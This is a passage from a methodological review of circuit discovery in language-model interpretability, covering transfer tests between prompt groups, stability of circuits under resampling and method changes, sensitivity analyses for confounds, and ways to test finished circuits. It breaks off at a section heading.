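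At first, the circuits looked specialised by word frequency. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. In the largest model, overlap averaged 0.385 within a frequency band and 0.366 between bands. The gap was small, but it was statistically reliable in all five models. Circuits for rare words were larger in every model except the smallest. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands were correct on 92 per cent of the common-word prompts, but circuits from the two commoner bands were correct on only 72 per cent of the rare-word prompts.

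To test what the differing edges do, they then started from the edges common to all five sets of prompts and added those found for only one set. In the largest model, the additions raised accuracy by 0.756 on the set they came from and by 0.733 on the others, so edges that had seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones. Across the five models, the benefit for other sets was 81 to 97 per cent of the benefit for the original set. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five sets recovered at least 99 per cent of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Requiring an edge to appear in all five sets was too strict, because the smaller group that remained recovered only 14 to 71 per cent.

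In another experiment, which did not depend on the circuits, Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the residual stream at the end of one prompt with that from a prompt in another band. In models with at least 160 million parameters, this switched the output to the other prompt's target at least 94 per cent of the time, and replacements from the same band did not switch it more often.

Repeating the search on new prompts from the same band also changed which edges it selected. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of the edges recurred in all three draws, yet each circuit performed about as well on the other draws' test prompts as on its own. If several edges can do the same job, a small change in the prompts can determine which edge ACDC removes first.

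#### Could the tests have missed a real difference?

Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect specialisation by building a task that requires it. The first token of each prompt determines whether a small transformer should copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the last word or look up the answer in a memorised table. Seven of the ten transformers they trained learned to do both. In six of the seven, disabling the later attention heads impaired only copying, and disabling the later MLPs impaired only lookup. This confirmed, before any circuit discovery, that copying and lookup used different components.

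On these six models, circuits transferred almost perfectly between draws of the same rule but averaged only 0.58 accuracy on the other rule. Edge overlap was 0.79 within a rule and 0.21 between rules, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore detect a complete change of mechanism in a tiny model trained for the purpose, but a partial change in a pretrained model would be harder to detect.

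For the copying tests to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a circuit's advantage on its own band, the advantage had to be at least 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, depending on the model. They found advantages of 0.016 to 0.029. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute these to counterfactual replacement values, because the advantage disappeared when they used zeros. However, the three largest models could hardly do the task with zeros. With average activations, the advantage grew to about 0.07 in two models, though it was not statistically significant. A weak effect of frequency therefore remains possible. ACDC also makes one decision per edge for all token positions, so it would miss an edge that works at different positions for rare and common words. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave similar results, with 94 to 99 per cent of the benefit carrying over between matched bands.

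#### Reconciling the two studies

The copying results are compatible with those of Rai and colleagues. Their sequence-completion task closely resembles copying, and its circuits transferred both ways in all nine comparisons. In Llama, the circuits for adding two numbers and for adding three had an overlap of only 0.36, yet they were equally faithful on both kinds of prompt. The seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction had overlaps of 0.30 to 0.48, so overlap alone could not have identified them. Circuits with different edges can implement the same mechanism, and a circuit that is highly faithful on a pooled dataset can combine several mechanisms.

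Circuit size may explain some of the 86 one-way transfers. In the copying study's largest Pythia model, rare-word circuits worked on common words much better than common-word circuits worked on rare words. This looks like one-way transfer, but Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to the rare-word circuits being larger.

### Families of IOI prompts

In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) avoided averaging by tracing a separate circuit for each IOI prompt. They wrote 3,000 prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders, and traced those that the model answered correctly. Their method, ACC++, needs no counterfactual prompt. It works backwards from the answer through the attention heads that contribute to it. For each head, it finds a small set of signals from earlier components. Without these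 signals, the head would attend much less to the token it reads from.

Clustering the circuits by overlap gave a different pattern in each model. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split by name order, which also affected the faithfulness scores described earlier. In Pythia-160M they grouped by wording, and in Gemma-2 2B neither property separated them clearly. A prompt property that matters in one model may therefore be unimportant in another of similar size.

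Name Mover Head 9.9 is in the circuits for both GPT-2 families, but it receives very different signals in each. In BABA prompts, where the right answer is the second name, four heads mark that name as the second item of a pair, and head 9.9 responds to the mark. In ABBA prompts, the right answer comes first, and the model identifies it by more general features of sentence structure. Conversely, head 3.2 in the BABA circuit and head 4.7 in the ABBA circuit receive similar signals, although they would count as a difference if the circuits were compared only by their components.

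A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and only 63 per cent of GPT-2's signals received descriptions that reliably distinguished them from random text. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that Franco and colleagues did not test whether circuits transfer between families. Pythia used mostly the same heads in the same way for two wordings that formed separate clusters, so at least some clusters may reflect vocabulary more than mechanism.

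### Grouping prompts by their edge scores

Rai and colleagues propose clustering as a standard step before discovery, which they call *data-driven circuit discovery*. Their version works as follows.

1. Score every edge separately on each prompt with EAP-IG.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99 per cent of the total absolute score.
3. Compress these lists of edges to 20 numbers per prompt and group similar prompts with a clustering algorithm.
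4. Run ordinary circuit discovery on each group.

When prompts from different tasks were mixed, every cluster contained prompts from only one task, in all three models. Clustering had mixed success within a task. For the seven pairs of variants whose circuits did not transfer in either direction, it placed 87 to 100 per cent of prompts in clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The clusters' circuits clearly worked on different variants in four of these pairs, and weakly did so in a fifth pair. Random splits of the prompts produced this kind of separation in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random splitting.

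The method's automatic rule for choosing the number of clusters also works poorly, typically returning ten on tasks with two or three variants. Rai and colleagues therefore set the number by hand within tasks, which a researcher with an unfamiliar dataset could not do. Prompts may also fall into different clusters even when they use the same mechanism. In GPT-2 and Llama, the simplest sequence-completion prompts formed their own cluster, although circuits transferred in both directions between them and the other variants. Rai and colleagues therefore treat clusters as hypotheses. Each score also depends on the counterfactual prompt, so a dataset with two styles of counterfactual could split by style.

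The main statistical objection to clustering prompts by edge score is that the scores are the outcome of the experiment. Suppose an edge has a true effect of 0.5 on every prompt, but random variation makes its measured score 0.2 on half of them and 0.8 on the rest. Clustering by score would separate the two halves, and the edge would seem four times as important in one group as in the other. On fresh prompts, both groups would average 0.5. Testing the circuits on held-out prompts, as Rai and colleagues did, helps expose such chance differences. It is safer still to cluster a pilot set, look for a property that distinguishes the groups, such as name order, and then write new prompts that deliberately vary it. Other researchers can then sort prompts into the same groups without running the model.

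### Blocking on suspected moderators

*Blocking* means dividing the prompts into groups by a property known in advance and comparing prompts within each group. For circuits, useful properties to block on are name order, the position of the item in question, the number of items, the wording, and whether the prompt uses names or labels. Crossing three such properties with two values each gives eight blocks. Varying one property at a time needs fewer prompts and makes a failed transfer easier to explain, but it can miss a change that occurs only when two properties vary together.

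Each block should have the same number of pairs and the same kind of counterfactual. The researcher finds at least two circuits per block, each from a separate draw of pairs, to see how much they vary by chance. Each circuit should include enough edges to reach the same faithfulness on its own block before the researcher tests it on held-out prompts from every block. Otherwise a weak circuit, such as Qwen's for lists of three, could look like a specialised one.

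The test should keep only the edges that the search selected. Some studies also keep every other edge leaving the circuit's components, which can hide a failure. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added these extra edges to the edges common to all five sets of prompts, accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points.

The table applies the rule to three results from Rai and colleagues. Each cell gives faithfulness on the first block, then on the second.

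| Blocks | Circuit from the first block | Circuit from the second block | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two or three numbers, Llama | 0.93, 0.90 | 0.93, 0.90 | Pool |
| Names or letters in IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.73, 0.56 | 0.60, 0.83 | Keep separate |
| First or eighth item, Qwen | 0.80, 0.27 | 1.22, 0.93 | Keep separate |

Researchers should pool blocks only if the circuits transfer in both directions to within a margin fixed beforehand. As with balance, the absence of a significant difference is not enough. The margin should also apply to scores that are too high. In the last row, the circuit for the eighth item transfers to the first by the original criterion, but its score of 1.22 overshoots the full model. Even if circuits transfer in both directions, both may contain the same two mechanisms if the researcher has not blocked on the property that separates them.

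If the blocks pass the transfer tests, the researcher can average their edge scores with weights that suit the chosen estimand. The paper should still report faithfulness for every block, since a pooled score can hide a block on which the circuit fails. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend transfer tests for any comparison of circuits across conditions. Using these tests to decide which blocks to pool adapts stratified analysis, and this use still needs testing in circuit research.

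## How large would an overlooked difference have to be to overturn the result?

Suppose an edge has an average score of 0.10 over 100 prompt pairs. Three kinds of error could make that score misleading. *Sampling noise* arises because another 100 pairs from the same generator would give a slightly different average. *Method error* comes from the researcher's choice of estimator and settings. *Bias* arises if the clean and counterfactual prompts also differ in a nuisance variable, so that part of the 0.10 is the effect of that variable.

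Adding prompts reliably reduces only sampling noise. If the score has a standard deviation of 0.05 from pair to pair, the standard error of the average is 0.005 with 100 pairs and 0.0005 with 10,000. But if a mismatch in length adds 0.03 to a true average of 0.07, the measured average stays near 0.10 in both cases. A *sensitivity analysis* calculates how strong such a mismatch would have to be to change the conclusion.

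### Changing the sample

Méloux and colleagues measured the exact patching effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual prompt pairs. On IOI and the greater-than task, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. For EAP scores, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. If the standard deviation doubles relative to the mean, a researcher needs four times as many pairs for the same precision. EAP also tended to underestimate the exact effects, and adding prompts does not correct that bias.

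If an edge's score has a standard deviation of half its mean, the standard error with 100 pairs is 5 per cent of the mean. An error that small can still change the circuit, because circuit discovery ranks thousands of edges, and many can have nearly equal scores. Suppose two edges have true averages of 0.052 and 0.050, and only one of them fits in the circuit. If their scores vary independently, a ranking based on 100 pairs will put them in the wrong order about 29 per cent of the time. With 10,000 pairs this would almost never happen.

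To see how much whole circuits change, Méloux and colleagues used the *bootstrap*, which imitates new samples by drawing from the existing one. They built each of 100 datasets by drawing prompt pairs from the original at random with replacement, so some pairs appeared several times and about 37 per cent typically did not appear. They then ran the discovery method on each dataset and compared the resulting circuits by Jaccard similarity. The similarity averaged 0.561 over eight combinations of model and task, which corresponds to about 72 shared edges for two circuits of 100 edges each.

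Paraphrasing the prompts gave a higher average, 0.799. These two averages understate the gap, because the paraphrasing test left out subject-verb agreement, where the bootstrap circuits were relatively stable. On the five combinations tested both ways, the averages were 0.43 for the bootstrap and 0.80 for paraphrasing.

The bootstrap experiment and the experiment with newly generated datasets probably differed in something besides how they varied the prompts, such as the size of the datasets or the circuits. I would be surprised if rewording prompts disturbed a circuit less than redrawing them did. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the bootstrap circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66 per cent of prompts, compared with 15 per cent for circuits from newly generated datasets. Redrawing prompts should not cause such a large gap by itself.

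Seth and colleagues report much steadier circuits. They ran EAP-IG on three samples of prompts for each of six models and two tasks, and the average overlap was between 0.80 and 0.92. Méloux and colleagues also report results for three of these model-task combinations, but they compared edges, while Seth and colleagues compared nodes (whole heads and MLPs).

| Model and task | Edges, bootstrap | Edges, new datasets | Edges, paraphrases | Nodes, new samples |
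|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, greater-than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

The models in these rows are the same, so differences between models cannot explain the disagreement. Part of it comes from the kind of resampling, since edge circuits from new datasets overlapped about as much as the node circuits did. Comparing nodes instead of edges also matters, because a head can stay in a node circuit even if most of its important connections change. The node circuits were also very large: in Llama-3.2-1B, EAP-IG kept 371 of 528 nodes, or 70 per cent. Two random selections of that size would have an overlap of about 0.54, whereas two random sets of a few dozen edges would share almost nothing. An overlap of 0.80 between node circuits is only 57 per cent of the way from 0.54 to a perfect match.

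Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average bootstrap overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Of their eight combinations, only agreement in GPT-2 small passes, with every resample giving the same circuit. A node circuit that keeps most of the model could pass much more easily, so a paper that uses this threshold should also report the circuit's size and the overlap expected by chance.

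How much circuits overlap across paraphrases depends on how different the paraphrases are. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, using templates with quite different sentence structures. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. In one test, they ran the prompt "The teachers the parent" with the circuit from "The senators like to watch television shows and". The full model gave the correct verb form 0.12 more probability than the wrong form, but with the borrowed circuit the wrong form led by 0.22. Collecting more prompts from one template would make its circuit more stable, but would not make that circuit work on the other template.

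### Changing the method

Méloux and colleagues kept the data fixed and varied the discovery method on the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The table compares five of their circuits. The shared-edge counts follow from the circuit sizes and overlaps they report. "Error" is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model disagree.

| Estimator | How it combines scores | Replacement values | Edges | Shared with first circuit | Error |
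|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | Sum | Average activations | 28 | 28 | 19% |
| EAP-IG | Sum | Counterfactual prompt | 16 | 16 | 20% |
| EAP | Sum | Counterfactual prompt | 23 | 15 | 20% |
| EAP-IG, blending activations instead of prompts | Sum | Counterfactual prompt | 17 | 4 | 20% |
| EAP-IG | Median | Counterfactual prompt | 10 | 3 | 20% |

Changing only the replacement values gave a smaller circuit that lay entirely inside the first one. Using the median as well left only three edges in common. All five circuits had nearly the same error, so a researcher could not have used error to choose between them.

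When they varied several settings at once for the same task in GPT-2 small, they obtained 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them, so the choice of edges was far from random, but just 94 edges appeared in at least 30 per cent of the circuits. The most frequent edge, from the layer 10 MLP to the logits, appeared in 92 per cent. Reporting how often each edge recurs gives readers more information than a single circuit from one set of defaults.

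Quite different algorithms can disagree even more. Seth and colleagues compared EAP-IG on IOI with contextual decomposition, which traces contributions forward through the model and needs no counterfactual prompts. Both circuits scored at least 0.89 for faithfulness when counterfactual values replaced the excluded parts. EAP-IG's 15 highest-scoring components included 9 of the 15 heads that Seth and colleagues took from Wang and colleagues' circuit. Contextual decomposition's top 15 included none of those heads, and 12 of them were MLPs. High faithfulness is weak evidence for either ranking here, because any two circuits that each keep 70 per cent of the model's components must share at least 40 per cent of all the components in the model.

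Gradient-based estimates add their own error. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a function that adds the outputs of two branches. As the input moves from its counterfactual to its clean value, one branch changes the output by two thirds and the other by 1, but integrated gradients give the weaker branch a score 11 per cent higher. This happens because they weight every step equally, and the weaker branch's activation moves fastest where the output does not respond to it. CEAP avoids this error by weighting the steps unequally.

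Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error in attribution patching to the way later parts of the network respond to a patch. Suppose a patch changes a component's activation by $\delta$. The gradient gives a first estimate of the effect on the output, $\hat\Delta$, and the leading error is $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. The ratio

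$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

is their reliability score. If the estimate is 0.10 and the leading error is −0.04, the score is 0.4 and the corrected estimate is 0.06. A score near 1 is a warning that even the sign may be wrong.

The curvature of the component cannot replace $H$. Across three families of models, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Zhang and Wang therefore recommend scoring every component, which takes little compute, and correcting only those with a high $\tilde R$. One correction takes about three times as much compute as an ordinary backward pass. For large patches, they divide the change into several steps and correct each one, which reduced the error by up to 82 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B.

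Averaging over more prompts reduces gradient error only if the error is positive on some pairs and negative on others. If it usually has the same sign, the average converges to the wrong value. For a small circuit, a researcher can check the edges near the cut-off with exact patching.

Changing the strength of the counterfactual also changes the estimand, so it needs separate treatment. In the noise experiment on GPT-2 small by Méloux and colleagues, the overlap between circuits was most erratic around an amplitude of 0.2. They recommend repeating the search at several amplitudes. An edge that appears only near one amplitude may still be real, but a paper reporting it should limit the claim to changes of that size.

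### Hidden differences in matched natural text

When a researcher matches texts that other people wrote, an unmeasured variable may have influenced which texts have the target property. The statistician Paul Rosenbaum devised a way to calculate how strong that influence would have to be to overturn a finding.

Suppose a researcher pairs 100 toxic web comments with benign ones of the same length and topic, then measures how active a certain feature is on each comment. In 70 pairs, the toxic comment has the higher activation. In Rosenbaum's method, toxicity plays the role of a medical treatment, and the question is whether each comment in a matched pair was equally likely to be the toxic one. If so, and if toxicity has no effect on the feature, the toxic comment should have the higher activation in about half the pairs. Chance would produce 70 or more only about 4 times in 100,000.

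A hidden variable, such as the writer's anger, could bias that coin. Let $G$ be the greatest odds ratio that a hidden variable could produce within a pair (Rosenbaum writes it as $\Gamma$). With $G = 2$, one comment could have odds of up to 2 to 1 of being the toxic one. In the worst case, the comment with the higher activation always has those odds. The toxic comment would then have the higher activation with probability $G/(1+G)$, even if toxicity had no effect on the activation. The researcher repeats the test with this probability in place of one half.

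| $G$ | Probability in the worst case | Chance of 70 or more pairs out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.00004 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 0.025 |
| 1.6 | 61.5% | 0.049 |
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.28 |

The finding remains significant at the usual 5 per cent level up to about $G = 1.6$. A hidden variable of that strength would let someone pick out the toxic comment in 62 per cent of pairs. Swearing would probably identify it in more pairs than that, so if the pairs are not matched on swearing, 70 out of 100 is weak evidence that the feature responds to toxicity. The calculation uses the worst case for how the hidden variable relates to the feature, so a low $G$ does not mean that the finding is false.

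A larger sample with the same proportion lets the finding withstand a larger overlooked difference, but never one above 70/30, or about 2.33. With 700 out of 1,000 pairs, the limit is about 2.1. The test also assumes that the researcher chose the feature in advance. Among 30,000 features unrelated to toxicity, we would expect about one to reach 70 out of 100 by chance. The researcher should therefore choose features using one set of pairs and test them on another.

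Hand-written pairs do not fit Rosenbaum's model. The researcher writes both versions of a sentence and decides which one repeats the name, so no unknown process selected the clean prompt. If every counterfactual has a rarer name than its partner, name frequency identifies the clean prompt every time and the odds ratio is infinite. The bound is then uninformative, even if name frequency has no effect on the language model's output. The method also needs a separate outcome for each text, whereas a patching score is computed from a pair.

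#### Proportions and continuous outcomes

The *E-value*, introduced by Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding, suits outcomes that either occur or do not. Suppose a connection is active on 60 per cent of toxic comments and 30 per cent of matched benign ones, a ratio of $R = 2$. The E-value is

$$E = R + \sqrt{R(R-1)} = 3.41$$

A hidden variable linked equally strongly to toxicity and to the connection could explain the whole ratio only if each link had a ratio of at least 3.41. In the simplest case, the variable would be 3.41 times as common in toxic comments and would make the connection 3.41 times as likely to be active. If one link is stronger, the other can be weaker. For example, if swearing is eight times as common in toxic comments, it needs to make the connection only 2.33 times as likely to be active. Superficial features of text can predict the target very well, so an E-value that would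 reassure an epidemiologist may be too low for text.

Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett developed a measure for linear regression that also works for continuous outcomes, such as the strength of an activation. Let $t$ be the target's *t*-statistic, $df$ the regression's residual degrees of freedom and $f = |t|/\sqrt{df}$. Their *robustness value* is

$$RV = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{f^4 + 4f^2} - f^2\right)$$

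With $t = 5$ and 400 degrees of freedom, the robustness value is 0.22. A hidden variable that explained 22 per cent of the remaining variation in both the target and the outcome could reduce the estimate to zero. The researcher can compare this with a measured variable, for example by checking whether the hidden variable would have to be stronger than length. The robustness value, the E-value and Rosenbaum's bound come from medicine and social science, and applying them to circuits is a proposal.

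### Bias in hand-written pairs

For pairs the researcher wrote, *omitted-variable bias* gives a simpler calculation. For edge $e$,

$$\text{bias}_e = \gamma_e \times \bar\Delta$$

where $\gamma_e$ is the change in the edge's score for each unit of mismatch and $\bar\Delta$ is the average mismatch between the clean and counterfactual prompts. If one extra token in the clean prompt raises a score by 0.02, and the clean prompts are 1.5 tokens longer on average, length accounts for 0.03. An edge with a score of 0.10 would keep 0.07. Length could account for the whole score only if the average gap were 5 tokens.

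An edge can drop out of a circuit well before its score reaches zero, so the relevant limit is usually the cut-off for inclusion. The four invented edges below all have a cut-off of 0.06 and an average gap of 1.5 tokens.

| Edge | Score | Effect of one extra token | Corrected score | Gap that changes the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 2 tokens |
| B | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 12 tokens |
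| C | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.4 tokens |
| D | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.5 tokens |

Edges A and B stay in the circuit after the correction. Edge C drops out because nearly all of its score comes from length. Edge D enters because the mismatch had masked part of its effect. A researcher who checked only the edges already in the circuit would miss D, so the analysis should include edges just below the cut-off.

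#### Adding the nuisance on purpose

Measuring balance gives $\bar\Delta$, but estimating $\gamma_e$ requires an experiment. Circuit researchers can run this experiment by rewriting a prompt and testing the same model again.

1. Take pairs that already match on the nuisance variable.
2. Copy each pair and introduce the nuisance into one prompt, in the direction of the mismatch in the main dataset. Leave the target difference as it was.
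3. Score the edge on the original pair and on the copy, and subtract.
4. Repeat with several amounts of the nuisance, such as one, two and four tokens.
5. Average the differences and calculate a confidence interval.

The interval matters as much as the average. If one token changes the score by 0.02, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.03, a gap of 1.5 tokens changes it by 0.015 to 0.045. Edge A could therefore fall on either side of the cut-off.

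This experiment also works when every clean prompt in the main dataset is exactly one token longer than its counterpart. Regression cannot separate length from the target in that case, but the new pairs can vary length independently. The added words have meanings as well as length, which is a smaller problem, so the researcher should try several neutral phrases and see whether they give similar results.

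Extra tokens also shift the positions of the words that follow. Placing them at the start lets the researcher align the prompts from the end and patch the last token exactly, but EAP-IG cannot run on such a pair. Other variables are easier to handle. For example, the researcher can measure the effect of name frequency by replacing a common name with a rare one that is also a single token.

For a nuisance variable that nobody has thought of, both factors are unknown, but their product still has to reach a certain size to overturn the result. Suppose the researcher has measured length, frequency, punctuation and topic, and the largest bias from any of them is 0.03. An overlooked variable would have to produce a bias more than three times as large to account for a score of 0.10. If the researcher measured only minor variables, however, the largest bias among them is a poor guide to how much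 bias an overlooked variable could produce.

### When the effects do not add up

Multiplying the average mismatch by a constant effect is accurate when each extra token changes the score by the same amount. Suppose the change in score is 0.02 times the square of the gap in tokens. If half the pairs have no gap and the other half have a gap of three tokens, the average gap is 1.5, and multiplying it by the one-token effect of 0.02 gives a bias of 0.03. The actual bias is 0.09, because each mismatched pair contributes 0.18. A researcher can detect such a curve by testing several gap sizes, then use it to estimate the effect of each pair's own gap and average those effects.

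Effects can also level off. If one extra token changes the score by 0.02 and any larger number changes it by 0.03, no difference in length can account for a score of 0.10, although the simple formula gives a limit of five tokens.

The nuisance can also interact with the target. Write $\delta_T$ for the change in an edge's activation due to the target and $\delta_N$ for the change due to the nuisance, and suppose that these two changes simply add. The expansion used by Zhang and Wang then implies that patching both changes together has approximately the effect of each alone plus a cross term,

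$$\delta_T^\top H\, \delta_N$$

which belongs to neither variable. Since $H$ describes the response of the rest of the network, this term can be large even if the edge itself treats the two changes separately. The nuisance may also alter the context in which the patch takes place, and the expression does not cover that.

To measure the interaction, the researcher can add the nuisance difference to pairs with the target difference and to pairs without it. Suppose one extra token raises the score by 0.02 in pairs with the target difference and by 0.005 in pairs without it. With a length gap of 1.5 tokens, length alone adds 0.0075 to the score, and another 0.0225 arises only when length and the target change together. The paper should report length's contribution as a range from 0.0075 to 0.03, because there is no correct way to divide the joint part between the two variables.

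Mismatches may also interact. For example, mismatches in length and word frequency could each add 0.03 to a score when introduced separately but 0.08 when introduced together. If the main dataset contains both, the researcher can introduce them into well-matched pairs in the same combinations and amounts. The resulting change in score estimates their total bias without assuming that the separate effects add. If that bias is large enough to move edges across the cut-off, rewriting the main dataset's pairs is safer than subtracting the estimate.

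## How can a finished circuit be tested for dependence on a confound?

A sensitivity analysis adjusts edge scores one at a time. A researcher can also test a finished circuit as a whole, including one from someone else's paper. The original pairs are of little use for this, because a flaw in them affects both the search and the faithfulness score. The researcher has to change the prompts, break down the average score, or compare the circuit with others.

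### Testing with other counterfactuals

The most direct test keeps the circuit's edges fixed and measures faithfulness again with a different kind of counterfactual prompt. Suppose the clean prompts were longer than the original counterfactuals, and edges that respond to length were included in the circuit in place of edges for the target. With new counterfactuals of the same length as the clean prompts, the omitted target edges receive counterfactual values and faithfulness falls.

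Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, ran this test on protein language models, which read a protein as a sequence of amino acids. Each protein contained two copies of a segment, either identical or differing by some mutations. They hid one amino acid in one copy, and the model ESM-3 had to predict it, which it could do using the other copy. It was right 99 per cent of the time for exact repeats in natural proteins and 79 per cent for approximate ones. Every counterfactual altered the other copy and left the copy with the hidden amino acid unchanged.

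| Strategy | Change to the other copy | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Similar substitution | Each amino acid becomes its most likely evolutionary substitute | Biochemical character |
| Dissimilar substitution | Half the amino acids become their least likely substitutes | The other half |
| Permutation | The amino acids change places | The mix of amino acids |
| Masking | Every amino acid becomes a blank | Only the length |

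All four strategies lowered accuracy far more than the same change to a control segment, which lay equally far from the gap on the other side. Pomerants and colleagues then used each strategy to find a circuit large enough to reach a faithfulness of 0.85, and tested that circuit with the other three strategies. The circuits remained about as faithful. Similar substitution gave the smallest circuits, and the circuits from the other strategies contained most of the smallest circuits' components, especially for approximate repeats. Repeating the search for individual neurons with permutation recovered 83 per cent of the neurons found with similar substitution. The researchers conclude that the choice of counterfactual affects a circuit's compactness more than it affects the underlying mechanism.

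This is good evidence that a contrast can matter less than the earlier cases suggest, although some of the overlap would occur anyway. The main ESM-3 circuits kept nearly all the MLPs and about 158 of 1,152 attention heads, so two such circuits would share about a third of their components even if their heads were chosen at random.

The result probably carries over to text when the counterfactuals remove the same information in different ways. In their IOI experiments, Zhang and Nanda found almost the same heads whether they added noise to the second "John" or replaced it, when they measured logit difference. Changing the names in the first clause gave a different set. All four protein strategies change the same segment and preserve its length, so they provide little evidence about contrasts that change different parts of a prompt, such as the labels or the question in a multiple-choice test.

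Similar substitution, the closest match to the original protein, gave the smallest circuits. Some of the extra components in the larger circuits may respond to additional differences from the original, such as the blanks. Pomerants and colleagues instead credit similar substitution with ranking the relevant components better, and both explanations could be true.

High faithfulness under a new counterfactual shows that the circuit contains enough edges for the target, but the circuit may also contain edges that respond only to the nuisance, so a confound is still possible. Component overlap can reveal some of these edges. Hanna and colleagues found that overlap and faithfulness across tasks can lead to different conclusions, so a paper should report both. The MIB benchmark fixes each prompt's counterfactual, so its users have to set up the test with a new counterfactual themselves.

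### Searching for the nuisance

A *nuisance-only pair* differs in a nuisance variable but not in the target. Running discovery on such pairs is a negative control, because an edge that scores highly on them must be responding to something other than the target. In the earlier refusal example, harmful commands and harmless questions differed in both harmfulness and sentence form. A researcher could pair harmless commands with harmless questions of the same length, keep the metric ("Sorry" minus "Sure"), and see which edges of the original circuit score highly again. This searches the whole model, whereas adding a nuisance measures its effect only on chosen edges.

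Methods that keep the $n$ highest-scoring edges always return $n$ edges, even if sentence form hardly affects the output. The researcher should therefore count only edges whose scores on the nuisance-only pairs exceed the cut-off from the main study.

Even then, the model may need the shared edges for almost any task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits for six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions, in five models. The circuits of heads and MLPs that they found with EAP-IG had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56 between tasks. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLPs and three were heads. One of the heads attended mostly to the start-of-text marker.

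Circuits of individual MLP neurons were much more task-specific. Removing a task's own circuit lowered performance by 29.4 points more than removing another task's circuit, so overlap between neuron circuits is a stronger sign of a shared function. But the neurons varied greatly from prompt to prompt. Neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's prompts made up only about 4 per cent of a typical prompt's circuit.

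Two further experiments help to interpret shared edges. In the first, the researcher replaces the values of the shared edges with counterfactual ones on matched pairs that differ only in harmfulness, which shows whether these edges carry information about harmfulness. In the second, the researcher sets the same edges to zero on an unrelated task, which shows whether the model depends on them more generally. The table gives four possible results for a circuit of 100 edges, assuming harmfulness has a total effect of 3.0 on the matched pairs. The numbers are invented, and the interpretations are proposals.

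| Shared edges | Effect lost on matched pairs | Accuracy lost on an unrelated task | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | 1 point | Sentence form contributed little to the circuit. |
| 40 | 0.1 | 2 points | The shared edges respond mainly to sentence form. |
| 40 | 2.0 | 2 points | The shared edges respond to both form and harmfulness. |
| 40 | 2.0 | 45 points | The shared edges are general machinery. |

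The second reading could be wrong if other edges make up for the loss of the shared ones. To check, the researcher can test the remaining 60 edges as a circuit of their own on the matched pairs. If they are as faithful as all 100, the circuit does not need the other 40.

In the last case, the overlap is not evidence of a confound, but it is a reason not to present those edges as specific to harm. Li and Subramani found that removing the components shared by two tasks usually did more damage than removing those found for only one. Addition was the exception. Removing the components found only for addition reduced accuracy by 95 per cent on that task and by 25 per cent on the others.

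### Edits that keep the answer

A circuit for the target variable should also keep working when the prompt is edited in ways that don't change the correct answer. The library by Seth and colleagues includes two such edits, paraphrasing the prompt and adding a distractor, which is an irrelevant but plausible sentence. The library divides the circuit's logit difference after the edit by its logit difference before, so a robust circuit should score close to 1.

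A circuit's logit difference can fall after an edit even if nothing is wrong with the circuit. Suppose adding a distractor lowers the full model's logit difference from 3.5 to 2.8 and the circuit's from 2.8 to 2.24. The ratio of the circuit's new logit difference to its old one is 0.8, but the circuit still reproduces 80 per cent of the full model's logit difference, as it did before the edit. The researcher should therefore also calculate the ratio of new to old for the full model. Both prompts in a pair need the same edit, because otherwise the edit becomes a difference between them.

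A paraphrase can also switch the model to a different mechanism. Wu and colleagues found that their agreement circuits differed between templates, and recommend testing any claim about a task circuit on new templates. If a circuit fails on a new template, the original pairs may still have been well matched, and the claim may have been too broad.

A more specific test uses one edit that preserves the suspected mismatch and one that removes it. Suppose every clean prompt ends with a question mark and every counterfactual with a full stop. The first edit adds the same neutral sentence to the start of both prompts, and the second gives both prompts a question mark. If the circuit stays faithful after the first edit but not after the second, it probably depends on punctuation. If it loses faithfulness after the first edit, it may depend on token positions or the template.

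Testing the existing circuit on the edited prompts is better than searching for a new one and comparing edges. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that even changing the names alters the circuits that EAP finds for IOI.

### The worst pairs

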